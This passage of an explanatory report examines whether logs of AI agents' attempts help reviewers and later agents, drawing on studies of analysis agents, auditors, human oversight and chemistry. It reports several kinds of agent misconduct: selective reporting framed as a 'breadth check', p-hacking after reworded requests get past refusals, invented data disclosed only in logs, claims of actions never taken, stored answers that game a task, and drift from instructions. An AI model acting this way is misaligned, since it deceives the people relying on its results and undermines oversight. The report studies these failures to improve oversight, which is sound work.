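In another test, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for government welfare. It ran the same regression for six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". Multiplying its p-value of 0.0123 by six would give 0.074, which is not significant. The replay method gave a multiplier of 2.4 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the finding remained significant. The agent had described its other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the replays show that the results influenced its choice.

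### When agents show restraint

The same model can select heavily in one setting and not at all in another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same restaurant data and request for the most compelling finding, and its multiplier was almost exactly 1, although it reported significant effects in 74 percent of the simulated trials. In one report on the restaurant data, it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It sometimes recognised the famous study, which might have influenced its choice, but disguising the data made almost no difference.

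*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that giving an AI agent an opinion could change its conclusions. The researchers assigned some Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents a favourable view of immigration and others an unfavourable one. They gave all the agents the same data and told them to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

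The researchers logged every model, so they could see where the gap came from. The gap was almost zero in the first round. It widened as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimate. The one with unfavourable views took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other decided that differences between countries had distorted it and added controls.

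A reader with all 100 models from one of these agents could see whether the agent had reported an unusually favourable one. But the list would still be skewed towards the agent's opinion, because the agent had stopped exploring in the other direction. Miao and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a reported result with the analyses of many agents that start from different views.

The effect of assigned opinions may already have disappeared. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned opinion. Yet GPT-6-Luna produced false findings in 98 percent of the simulated trials, so resisting one kind of pressure is little evidence that an agent will resist another.

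Two other studies from 2026, Asher and colleagues' *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* and Bertran and colleagues' *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also suggest that the wording of the request matters. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, a hint about the desired direction shifted the results only modestly, while explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates. Agents sometimes refuse to p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired p-value, but rewording the request to sound more respectable can get around the refusal.

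*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look for valid reasons to remove an inconvenient date from the data of an experiment comparing two versions of a product. Asher and colleagues found that rewording requests in this way bypassed coding agents' refusals. The team behind the product experiments now audits finished sessions for searches across many measures, exclusions made after seeing the results, and experiments extended because of them.

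Telling an AI agent to search for a favorable result doesn't always change its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told Claude Code and Codex to choose, from several defensible approaches, the one whose result best matched a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent for Claude Code and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for Codex, but neither increase was clearly more than chance. For Claude Code, the instruction mainly affected the verdict it drew from its estimates, which a reader who checked only the calculations would have missed.

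### Would replay make a list of attempts unnecessary?

The replay method needs only the agent, the prompt, the data and the final analysis, not a list of attempts. It also accounts for comparisons that the agent never ran. One could therefore argue that nobody has to record failed attempts as long as someone can rerun the agent.

This argument is weak because replay is not always possible. The method holds the model, the tools and the prompt fixed, but companies retire models, as Luo and colleagues discovered with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also assumes that the user does not change her instructions after seeing intermediate results. Real sessions often include several messages from the user, and replay can't show what she would have asked for if the first table had looked different, though a log at least preserves what she did ask for.

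The correction also assumes that the agent describes its final analysis accurately and that its code does what it should. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent", and suggest having a stronger model check the comparisons if the agent is weak. But it is a strong assumption, because most of the agents' papers in Lee and colleagues' study did not match their code. When a paper and its code don't match, a reviewer would need the record of the work before she could trust the correction.

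Replay can also fail if the agent rarely makes the same choice twice. In the simulated trials, 19 of 99 original analyses never came up again in 640 replays, so the method could not estimate a corrected p-value for them. The problem is worst with vague prompts such as "find me something interesting", which also leave the most room for selection. The method also requires independent units, such as people or restaurants, and does not cover time series or spatial data.

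Replays can also be expensive. Gunsilius and colleagues used 3,000 to correct one p-value in the restaurant study. An analysis in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that rate, 3,000 replays would cost about $5,000 and take 750 hours of agent time, although many could run at once. Using 240 replays would cost about $400 but give a less precise answer. Such spending could be reasonable for an important paper, but hardly for every table in it. Keeping the log of the original run costs almost nothing by comparison.

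Testing on fresh data can be an easier check. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' chosen analyses on new simulated datasets with no effects, between 4.1 and 5.9 percent of the results were significant, about the rate a valid test should give. A researcher could get the same protection by hiding part of her data until the agent has committed to an analysis, although this would leave less data for both choosing the analysis and testing it. She would also need a record showing that the agent had not seen the hidden part.

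Finally, replay only corrects a p-value. A reader cannot learn from it that the agent tested its method on invented data, and the shop owner cannot learn from it that an index would have made her page faster. Replay is most useful for estimating the effect of choices that the agent would have made with different data, which is where a list of attempts is weakest. Someone still has to keep a record of what the agent actually tried.

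## What a reviewer can find with and without the record of attempts

Suppose the shop owner asks another developer to review the new orders page before it goes live. The developer has the changed files and the agent's report, so he can read the new query, run the tests and time the page himself. If the page still took 2 seconds, he would find out without opening the log. But he would learn very little about how the agent arrived at the query, and some of that history bears on whether the owner should accept it.

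### Questions the finished work leaves open

The reviewer cannot tell how many things the agent tried. This hardly matters for the orders page, but in a research project he would need the number to judge how much choosing among attempts might have inflated the result.

The reviewer also cannot tell why the agent kept this version. He would naturally assume it was the fastest one the agent found, and he would need the log to learn that it wasn't.

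When the index slowed the import, the agent also changed the success criterion midway, judging its attempts by a second standard that the owner had never set. This may have been sensible, but without the log the reviewer wouldn't know about the decision and couldn't question it. An agent can also loosen a criterion. If the owner had asked for a page that loads in under 0.3 seconds and the agent had settled for 0.5, the reviewer would need her original request to notice the change, and the log to see that one attempt had met her target.

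The result may also be fragile. The 0.5 seconds could be a single timing or the best of ten, and the tests might have passed only on the third try. The log would show what happened, but the reviewer can get better evidence by timing the query and running the tests several times. In research, where repeating a run can take days, the log may be the only evidence the reviewer has time to get.

An attempt that was undone can also leave effects behind. The shop's agent dropped the index and deleted the migration file. If it had deleted the file but forgotten the index, the final files would be the same. The agent would have timed its rewritten query on a database that still had the index, and the page might be slower on the live one. If the agent had rented a cloud server for the cache, the shop might go on paying for it after the cache code was gone. The reviewer could find either problem by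 inspecting the database or the cloud account, but only if he had a reason to look there.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 tool calls in their sessions (0.3 percent) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting the history on a shared server. That averages roughly one for every five sessions, although a few sessions may account for most of them, and many of the calls may have deleted nothing of value. The patterns cover only files and version history, so they would miss a changed database or a forgotten server.

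Whether the log or the finished work is the better source depends on the claim being checked. In one of the cases that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, an agent reported that it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project. The log contains commands for inspecting a test run and reading files, but none that creates a pull request. If a colleague had opened it, a reviewer who found the pull request without checking the log would wrongly believe the agent. But some agents reported totals, such as "added 62 new tests", that the researchers could not confirm from the log. A reviewer could check that claim more easily by counting the tests in the files.

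### An AI auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much the record helps an AI auditor. They used projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the two research systems whose choice of results they had tested, to assemble 200 cases for each of four faults. Half of each 200 had the fault. The auditor, a 2025 preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to decide whether the fault was present. In one condition, it received the task description, the finished paper and rules for detecting that fault. In the other, it also received the logs and code.

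| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Accuracy, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 67% | 52% | 57.5% | 87% | 42% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 47% | 56% | 45.5% | 83% | 22% | 80.0% |
| Choosing flattering measures | 42% | 44% | 49.0% | 76% | 29% | 73.5% |
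| Selective reporting of the best test results | 32% | 25% | 53.5% | 67% | 27% | 70.0% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. It suspected selective reporting in 32 percent of the projects that had it and in 25 percent of those that didn't. With the logs and code, it found twice as many of the real cases and raised hardly any more false alarms.

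Luo and colleagues report a p-value below one in ten million for each of the four improvements, which looks too small to be explained by selective reporting. On the same kind of test, 107 and 140 correct answers out of 200 give a p-value of about 0.001, and even at that value chance is an unlikely explanation.

A reviewer who sees only the paper can miss invented data, as a run of Agent Laboratory shows. The paper reported a test score of 66 percent, which looked unremarkable because a legitimate method could have reached about 70 percent on the real data. The system explained only in its logs that it had made up the data to speed up training or prototyping.

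The auditor would be less useful if selective reporting were rare. If 100 of 1,000 papers reported selectively, the auditor with the logs and code would flag 67 of them, along with 243 of the 900 sound papers, so only about one in five flagged papers would have reported selectively. With the paper alone, it would be one in eight. A journal could use such an auditor to decide which papers to examine more closely, but should not reject a paper solely because the auditor flagged it.

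The experiment has other limits. The auditor is now an old model, and a stronger one might do better in either condition. It was also told which fault to look for, and a reviewer usually doesn't know that in advance.

The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, particularly those the systems rarely or never committed. To create a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, which could be one reason the auditor did best on leaks.

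Because the auditor received the logs and code together, the experiment cannot show how much each one helped. The code alone might be enough to find a leak, since the mistake is in the lines that divide the data. For selective reporting, the logs probably helped more than the code, because code does not contain the scores of discarded runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor also cannot find anything that was never logged. They recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code with AI-generated papers. Their results support requiring both, but a journal that asked only for code might gain much less.

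### Questions about dead ends

A more direct way to test a record of failures is to ask questions about them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) wrote 35 questions about seven open-ended machine-learning tasks that many agents had already attempted. They asked, for example, which approaches had failed and what had been learned from one of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question in a fresh context, using either a polished write-up of the official solution with its source code or a structured package that also recorded earlier agents' dead ends. Another model graded the answers and gave half marks for partly correct ones.

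The agents scored 15.7 percent with the write-up and code, and 81.4 percent with the package. Much of this gap comes from how the test was designed. The tasks had no published papers, so the researchers had a language model create the write-ups from the official solutions. The answers to the questions were in the transcripts of earlier runs, which went into the package but not into the write-ups, so an agent with only a write-up had almost no chance of answering correctly, however well it read. The researchers also drew some of the questions from the package.

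The write-ups were poor in other respects too. Agents using them scored 51.4 percent on ordinary questions about methods and results for the same seven tasks. Agents that had real papers, often with code, scored 89.8 percent on the same type of question. Unusually thin write-ups may therefore explain some of the gap.

The 81.4 percent is more informative than the gap because it shows that an agent can usually find a failure in a well-organised record. The search took about 139,000 tokens per question, compared with 58,000 for the agents that searched the write-up and soon gave up. A fairer test would compare the package with the raw transcripts, since both contain the failures.

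Liu and colleagues also recorded a dead end in their own work. When they added material to the packages during development, agents became worse at answering the questions about failures. They cut the code folders by about two thirds, hoping that accuracy would return to around 80 percent, but it stayed at 57.5 percent. They concluded that even 200 extra lines of text could make the failures hard to find. The information was still in the package, so a reviewer who only checked that the failures were on record would not have noticed the problem.

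### When people read the record

Raw logs are often far longer than 200 lines, and both people and models have struggled with them. In 2025 tests on TRAIL, a benchmark for finding errors in raw agent logs, leading models located only a small fraction of the errors. Current models may do better.

A good display helps people find things in a work log. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about the work of research agents, such as how an agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. They used either a standard viewer or a new one that had timelines and separated types of action more clearly. Both viewers offered the same categories of information. With the new one, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93 percent correctly instead of 80, though one participant's score of 50 percent with the standard viewer exaggerates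 the difference in accuracy.

The answers to these questions were in the record, so someone could get them all right and still not know whether the agent's result was any good. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this harder judgement, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its steps with screenshots and explanations. What they read was therefore partly the agent's own account.

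In one study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of these six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent when it said it had put three items in a shopping cart, but it had added only two.

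In another study, which compared different summaries of the agent's work, people recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, so a clear account of how an agent worked can make a bad result more convincing.

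The researchers then built an interface that linked the checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
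| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more errors and were more confident about the ones they missed. The two additional correct judgements came from participants who no longer rejected a correct answer. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference.

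The study compares two ways of presenting the agent's full trace. Participants had the trace in both conditions, so the results do not show that a record is useless. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for without success and which other paths it could have taken, but neither display fully showed this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that future displays could summarise dead ends.

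They also found that people change their own criteria as they work. One participant asked for all the recipes of a certain kind, noticed that the agent had returned five out of six, and decided this was "probably good enough". A reviewer who finds that a criterion changed should therefore check whether the agent or the user changed it. The user's messages in the session transcript may show who did, if she mentioned changing her mind.

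### What developers check instead

In everyday work, many developers hardly look at the record. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These users rarely monitored an agent's actions or reasoning while it worked, and the few who did mostly skimmed. When reviewing finished work, they relied on four shortcuts, none of which would have revealed the index to the shop owner's reviewer.

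| Shortcut | What happens with the slow query |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a guide to what it did | The plan includes a cache, a check for a missing index and an archive table, but the page uses none of them |
| Taking passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests pass with the index and with the rewrite, so they cannot show that the agent chose between them |
| Spot-checking the code and the agent's summary | Both leave out the discarded attempts |
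| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | A reviewer who knows little about databases might not think to ask about an index |

A reviewer would not find the index by reading more carefully either. One developer told the researchers that he read and approved every line of code for serious software, but those lines don't include discarded attempts.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to do without the log. People who now let agents work for a day or more may have different habits.

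Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed similar behaviour in four software engineers who used an agent to write a script for processing Excel files. The engineers read the plan with some care, but their attention dropped once the agent began to work, and two looked away from the screen. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained. They mainly remembered the steps that led to the correct output. Four people are too few to establish how common this is.

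One engineer did look more closely after noticing inconsistencies in the output. If people mostly investigate when something looks wrong, nothing would prompt the reviewer of the orders page to open the log.

### Searching the log with a question in mind

A reviewer can benefit from a log without reading all of it. He could ask a second agent to list every timing in the log with the command that produced it, and then check the important entries himself. For the orders page, this would take a few minutes and reveal the 0.2 seconds and the slower import.

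This works because the reviewer has a specific question that the log can answer. The auditor in the experiment by Luo and colleagues and the people who looked up facts for Zhao and colleagues also had such questions. Judging whether the work is good is much harder, and participants in the browser study missed nearly half of the wrong answers even though they could see the agent's steps.

Even a thorough search leaves some questions open. The log records the import's running time, but only the owner can decide whether three more minutes at night would bother anyone. The reviewer also cannot learn from the log whether the archive table would have been better than all three attempts, because the agent never built it.

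## What the next researcher or agent gains from recorded failures, and when they mislead

A note about the discarded cache would save the next agent on the shop's orders page from building it again. But a careless note, such as "caching breaks the tests", could lead that agent to rule out caching altogether, even though the first cache probably needed only a small repair.

### Failed reactions as training data

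Some of the best evidence that old failures are useful comes from chemistry. Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College in Pennsylvania makes new crystalline materials, largely by trial and error. Norquist told Haverford College that a paper on five compounds describes five reactions, but that finding the right conditions might have taken a hundred. The unpublished reactions stayed in the laboratory's notebooks.

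In 2016, he and his colleagues published a study in *Nature* that used these notebooks to predict which new reactions would work. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, they compiled nearly 4,000 reactions from the previous decade, many of them failures. They focused on a family of solids containing vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic ingredient. They described each reaction by nearly 300 properties and trained a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate groups of examples, such as reactions that did and didn't form crystals.

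The team then tried organic ingredients that the laboratory had never used. The model's recommended conditions produced crystals 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. ChemistryViews reports that the model's success rate did not depend on how closely the new ingredients resembled the old ones.

This method needed the failures, because a program cannot learn to tell successes from failures without examples of both. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them, because the chemists had also been able to learn from these failed reactions, which came from their own laboratory. The model's advantage may come partly from using hundreds of properties at once.

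The team also turned the model into a flowchart that people could read, which led to three new hypotheses. One concerned polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts the charges in a molecule. It mattered in a way the chemists had not expected from experience. For example, when the organic ingredient had low polarizability, they had to pay attention to how sodium behaved.

Later work suggests that failures help most when successes are rare. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, trained a model to predict reaction outcomes. On a carefully controlled dataset, it performed as well as the best existing models after training on as few as 20 successful reactions and at least 40 times as many unsuccessful ones. A laboratory starting on an unfamiliar problem often has many failures and hardly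 any successes too.

Most chemists still don't publish their failures. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, lists the missing negative results as a limit on current models and says the culture will probably take a long time to change. Some researchers create artificial negative examples instead, as *Enhancing chemical synthesis* describes. This is a reasonable workaround, but a reaction a computer labelled a failure might work if someone tried it.

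Even a complete notebook covers only what people chose to try. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019) examined 557 attempts by three students to make vanadium borates over three years. The students ran almost all of them at pH 8. A later researcher could learn a good deal from their notebooks about what fails at pH 8, but almost nothing about whether the same ingredients would react at pH 5. Choosing experiments at random is one way to avoid this bias. Granda (2018) describes a robot that began with random combinations of ingredients and classified each mixture as reactive or non-reactive. After trying about a tenth of the possible combinations, it could predict the reactivity of the rest with over 80 percent accuracy.

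### How much rediscovery costs

Agents produce failures much faster than chemistry students, and each new agent usually starts without earlier agents' experience. Liu and colleagues, who tested whether agents could answer questions about dead ends, also analysed 24,008 runs by 21 models, collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. Failed runs accounted for 90.2 percent of the money spent and 59.2 percent of the tokens.

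The main text describes these as runs on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended AI research tasks, but according to the appendix they cover 228 tasks, many of them much simpler. The failure rate was 73.4 percent on RE-Bench and 0.7 percent on the simplest group. The typical failed run used 113 times as many tokens as a successful one, but this figure is hard to interpret because it partly compares hard tasks with easy ones.

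The researchers counted a run as failed if it didn't reach the task's reference score. This is a strict definition. In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a calculation that takes about 4.8 milliseconds at the start and 1.6 in the reference solution. An agent that got it down to 1.8 milliseconds would count as failed, although its work could be very useful to the next agent.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Failed runs made up 31.6 percent of all runs and used 2.58 million tokens on average, compared with 300,000 for the others. Those averages would put the failed runs' share of all tokens at about 80 percent, not the published 59.2 percent, so the totals are best treated as rough.

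Much of this work is unavoidable, because someone has to explore a dead end before anyone can record it. Liu and colleagues say that the failed runs were not wasted effort, and that waste occurs only when a later agent repeats the exploration because it has no record of it. They estimate that 14.4 percent of all tokens went to failed runs that found solutions other agents had already produced. This comes closer to measuring duplicated work, but it counts rediscovered solutions rather than rediscovered dead ends. An agent can also read about a failure and still not find anything better, so sharing records could save much less work than the headline figures suggest.

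### An early lead that did not always last

Liu and colleagues tested whether a record of failures helps agents on five RE-Bench tasks. For each task, two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to improve the same official solution, with up to eight hours and $50 each. As in their question-answering test, one agent had a write-up and source code, and the other had a package that added earlier agents' failed and partly successful attempts, with advice drawn from them. The researchers removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the official solution, so neither agent could copy a better one.

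The table gives scores the researchers reported during the runs, which are not always the final scores. Lower scores are better in the first three tasks, and higher scores are better in the last two.

| Task | Official solution | With the record | Without the record | Better final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a calculation on a graphics chip | 0.47 | 0.47 at minute 11 | 0.38 at minute 37 | Without |
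| Train a language model without several standard operations | 1.13 | 1.02 at best | 0.69 at best | Without |
| Repair a language model with a scrambled vocabulary table | 0.26 | 0.246 at minute 181 | 0.250 at minute 180 | With |
| Train a small model to chat | 0.85 | 0.126 at minute 167 | 0.443 at minute 223 | With |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve 165 programming problems | 21 solved | 78 solved at minute 269 | 68 solved at minute 445 | With |

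Liu and colleagues report that the agent with the record made a useful first move earlier than the agent without it on all five tasks. The programming problems are the clearest case. An earlier agent had written some of the answers itself instead of leaving them to GPT-3.5. It solved about 16 problems, fewer than the official solution, so the run counted as a failure. But the record included advice to use the idea and not to spend time on better prompts. The agent with the record was planning a collection of answers within ten minutes, while the agent without it spent more than six hours, mostly on prompts, before it had the same idea.

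This was debatable as progress, because the task was to write a program that gets GPT-3.5 to solve the problems, and storing ready-made answers to the test problems arguably defeats that purpose. The record may only have helped the agent find a loophole sooner. Its warning about prompts was also too pessimistic. According to the record, the simpler prompting methods earlier agents had tried could solve at most 5 to 10 percent of problems, but the agent without the record solved 39 problems, or 24 percent, before it began adding its own answers.

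The repair task shows how an agent can lose track of its own failures. At minute 19, the agent without the record tried to work out the original order of the table's 50,257 rows. It gave up because its answer contained only 43 different values. At minute 350, it wrote a new program to try the same approach again. The researchers say it had forgotten its earlier failure. The agent with the record never tried this, because the record listed it as a dead end. Still, the benefit was modest, because the two agents had nearly identical scores after three hours.

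An agent won't always act on a warning in the record. In the chat task, a second AI model chose the best of several answers, and the agent trained its model on the winners. Some winners were empty or contained only punctuation, and training on them made the model worse. The record described this problem and how to filter out the bad answers, but the agent with the record still ran into it, and its score fell to 0.126, far below the untrained model's 0.615.

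On the other two tasks, the agent without the record overtook the one that had it. In the graphics-chip task, it noticed that all the input numbers were between −10 and 9 and could be stored in a quarter of the space. This idea was not in the record. The agent with the record mentioned it once but never tried it, and kept working on the design the record recommended. In the restricted language model task, the agent without the record chose one design early and improved it for eight hours. The agent with the record built and trained the alternatives it had read about, none of which beat the simpler design.

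The results were different with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with it, the agent with the record did better on both. It scored 0.27 against 0.64 on the graphics chip task and 0.73 against 1.03 on the language model task (lower is better on both). The newer model, given the same record, scored 1.02 on the language model task, worse than the older model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a record helps most when it contains ideas the agent could not have found on its own. A stronger agent may have better ideas and get less out of the record.

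This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. It had 14 runs, one for each combination of task, model and material, and two runs of the same agent can differ a lot by chance. If the record made no difference, the agent that had it would still win at least three of five tasks half the time. The early lead on all five is somewhat stronger evidence, but the researchers had already read the runs when they decided what counted as a useful first move.

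The software also reminded agents every 15 turns to go back to the folders that held the failure record. The reminders may have made the agents follow the record more closely, which could have increased both the early benefit and the later harm.

### Remembering a failure without understanding it

In those experiments, the researchers' software sorted and interpreted the earlier attempts before the next agent saw them. An agent that keeps its own notes has to work out for itself what went wrong. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this in puzzle games played with a mouse.

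In the game Bolt Unscrew, screws hold a set of boards in place. The player frees a board by moving its screws to empty holes elsewhere. There are only a few such holes, and a player who fills the last one without freeing a board loses the level. The only sign of this is that the screws stop moving.

The researchers put GPT-5.6-Sol in 24 of these lost positions. In 16, it attributed the problem to a mistake in carrying out a move, such as a click that had not registered. It got back to a playable board in only 8 of the 24. When the researchers told it that the position was lost, it got back to a playable board in 23 of 24, but restarting did not lead to a better plan. Of the 45 runs that recovered after being told, some of which were also given the name of the restart button, 34 reached another dead end within minutes, and none completed the level.

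The researchers then tested whether notes on the failure would help. They had the agent retry each of 24 failed attempts from the same restarted board, with a five-minute limit. It retried once with no history, once with its ordinary history and once with a structured account it had written. The account covered what it had done, what had happened, what it suspected had gone wrong and what it planned to do next. A smaller follow-up used six failures and three models. The last column of the table covers only the follow-up.

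| What the agent had | Levels completed | Retries that reached the same dead end again |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0 of 42 | 12 of 18 |
| Ordinary history | 0 of 42 | 16 of 18 |
| Structured account of the failure | 0 of 42 | 15 of 18 |

None of the 126 retries completed a level. The agents with some memory of the failure returned to the same dead end slightly more often than those without, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated 15 of the retries, 8 ended differently.

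The agent's structured accounts of the first 24 failures help explain why they didn't work. In all 24, the agent blamed the failure on execution or missing observations. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and in 15 accounts it told itself to continue with the plan that had just failed. The accounts had sections for the failure and for the next attempt, so someone checking only whether the agent had filled them in would have found nothing wrong.

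Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent's history often stopped before the final, lost position, so the agent could not always see the dead end when it wrote its account. But in several cases, earlier screenshots showed that the holes were full.

The researchers didn't test a correct account, so the study doesn't show that one would have been useless. The levels may also have been too hard for these agents to finish in five minutes with any kind of note. Another part of the study suggests that accurate information helps somewhat. When the researchers gave the agent the rules of each game, it could state 88 percent of them correctly, up from 43 percent, and it completed 60 percent of the levels, up from 50 percent.

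A human player also reached dead ends in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew, but solved every level. On one hard level, the player filled all the free holes without removing a board, then changed the opening moves and removed 12 of the 14 boards on the second attempt, and succeeded on the third. GPT-6-Astra, a stronger agent that could also write code to search for moves, made the same opening mistake five times and finished the level on its eighth attempt. This is only one person and one level, but it shows how a failure can be useful when the player identifies its cause.

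### When to distrust a recorded failure

A wrong record of a failure can be harder to correct than a wrong record of a success. Someone will probably try to use a method recorded as working and find out that it doesn't, but a recorded failure gives the next agent a reason not to try the method, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

The most basic mistake is to record the wrong cause. If an agent attributes a failed move to a missed click when the holes are actually full, the next player will just click more carefully. Recording what happened separately from the suspected reason would help, because the next player can use an observation such as "All free holes are full and 20 boards remain" even if the explanation beside it is wrong. If the agent tested the cause, the entry should include the test so that readers can tell a tested explanation from a guess.

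A related mistake is to draw too broad a conclusion. "Caching breaks the tests" sounds like a fact about all caches, but the shop's agent tried only one. "The cached list was missing an order that the customer had just placed" is still short and suggests what to fix. The detector agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made this mistake on a larger scale when it ruled out six approaches with small tests and concluded that no detector could work. A successor would need to know which six it had tried, and how thoroughly, to see what was left to try.

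A recorded failure can also stop applying when conditions change. The shop's agent dropped the index because it slowed the nightly import from 5 minutes to 8. If the shop later switches to a faster import, that reason may disappear, but "index rejected" would stay in the record. An entry with the timings and the reason lets the next agent see that the decision depended on the import. In research, a reader may need to know the data, software version, hardware or time available to tell whether a failure still applies.

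The next agent may be more capable than the one that failed. The advice on designs for the restricted language model came from runs by older Claude models, and Liu and colleagues believe it no longer suited Claude Sonnet 4.6. They suggest recording which class of model produced each entry, so that later agents can discount it. The effort behind a failure matters too, since a design that an agent dropped after one crash deserves another look sooner than one that several agents worked on for days.

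Recording the best score so far needs similar care. In the repair task, the record showed that none of 19 earlier runs had matched the official solution, so the new agent followed that solution closely and did well. In the graphics-chip task, the agent treated the best earlier result as a limit and spent its time confirming it. An entry should report the best score as the highest reached in the runs so far, without implying that a higher one is impossible.

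Liu and colleagues also suggest hiding parts of the record from agents that may do better without them. A simple way is to have an agent propose its own approaches before it reads about earlier ones, or to run one agent with the record and one without. Running two agents roughly doubles the cost, so it makes more sense for an important research question than for the shop's orders page. If the next agent there suspects that the cache could work after all, it can build one and run the tests in a few minutes.

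## What a record of attempts should contain and how its completeness can be checked

A log contains the evidence about an agent's attempts, but it is hard to find there. The agent's report is easy to read but may cover only the attempt it kept. An attempt list addresses both problems with one short entry for every attempt, including those that failed or that the agent abandoned. Several research teams already have their agents keep something like it.

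### Keep, discard or crash

The simplest attempt list is a table with one row per run. Many such tables follow autoresearch, a program the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. In autoresearch, an agent edits a single file to improve a single score, and each experiment has a fixed time limit (Fortune, 2026).

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) adapted this loop to a forecasting problem. The agent had to combine 23 forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one with the smallest possible error. It could edit only the script that combined them, and a separate program scored each version. After each run, the agent added a table row containing the version's identifier, its score, a one-line description and a status. The status was "keep" if the version beat the best score so far, "discard" if it did not, and "crash" if it produced an error or ran for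 more than 30 minutes.

Shin ran the search three times. The last two columns give the winning version's error divided by the error of a simple average of the forecasts, so a figure above 1 means the winning version did worse than the average.

| Search | Experiments | Kept | Discarded | Crashed | Relative error during the search | Relative error on later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 42 | 188 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
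| 2 | 228 | 61 | 164 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 201 | 46 | 152 | 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

Shin assembled the later data, from 2017 to 2025, only after the searches had ended. All three winners looked worse on it, and the third did worse than the simple average. A reader could not have used the number of attempts to decide which winner to trust, because the three searches were about equally long.

The table was more useful for showing how the agent departed from its instructions. Shin had told it to tune one method and not combine it with others, but had also encouraged "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. By experiment 138 of the third search, the agent was blending in a second method. The final script alone would show the blend, but not when the agent started using it or what it had tried before.

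The agent wrote each row before it decided whether to keep the version, so an interruption could not erase a discarded attempt. After a restart, the agent compared the last row with the latest commit and tested any version that was missing from the table.

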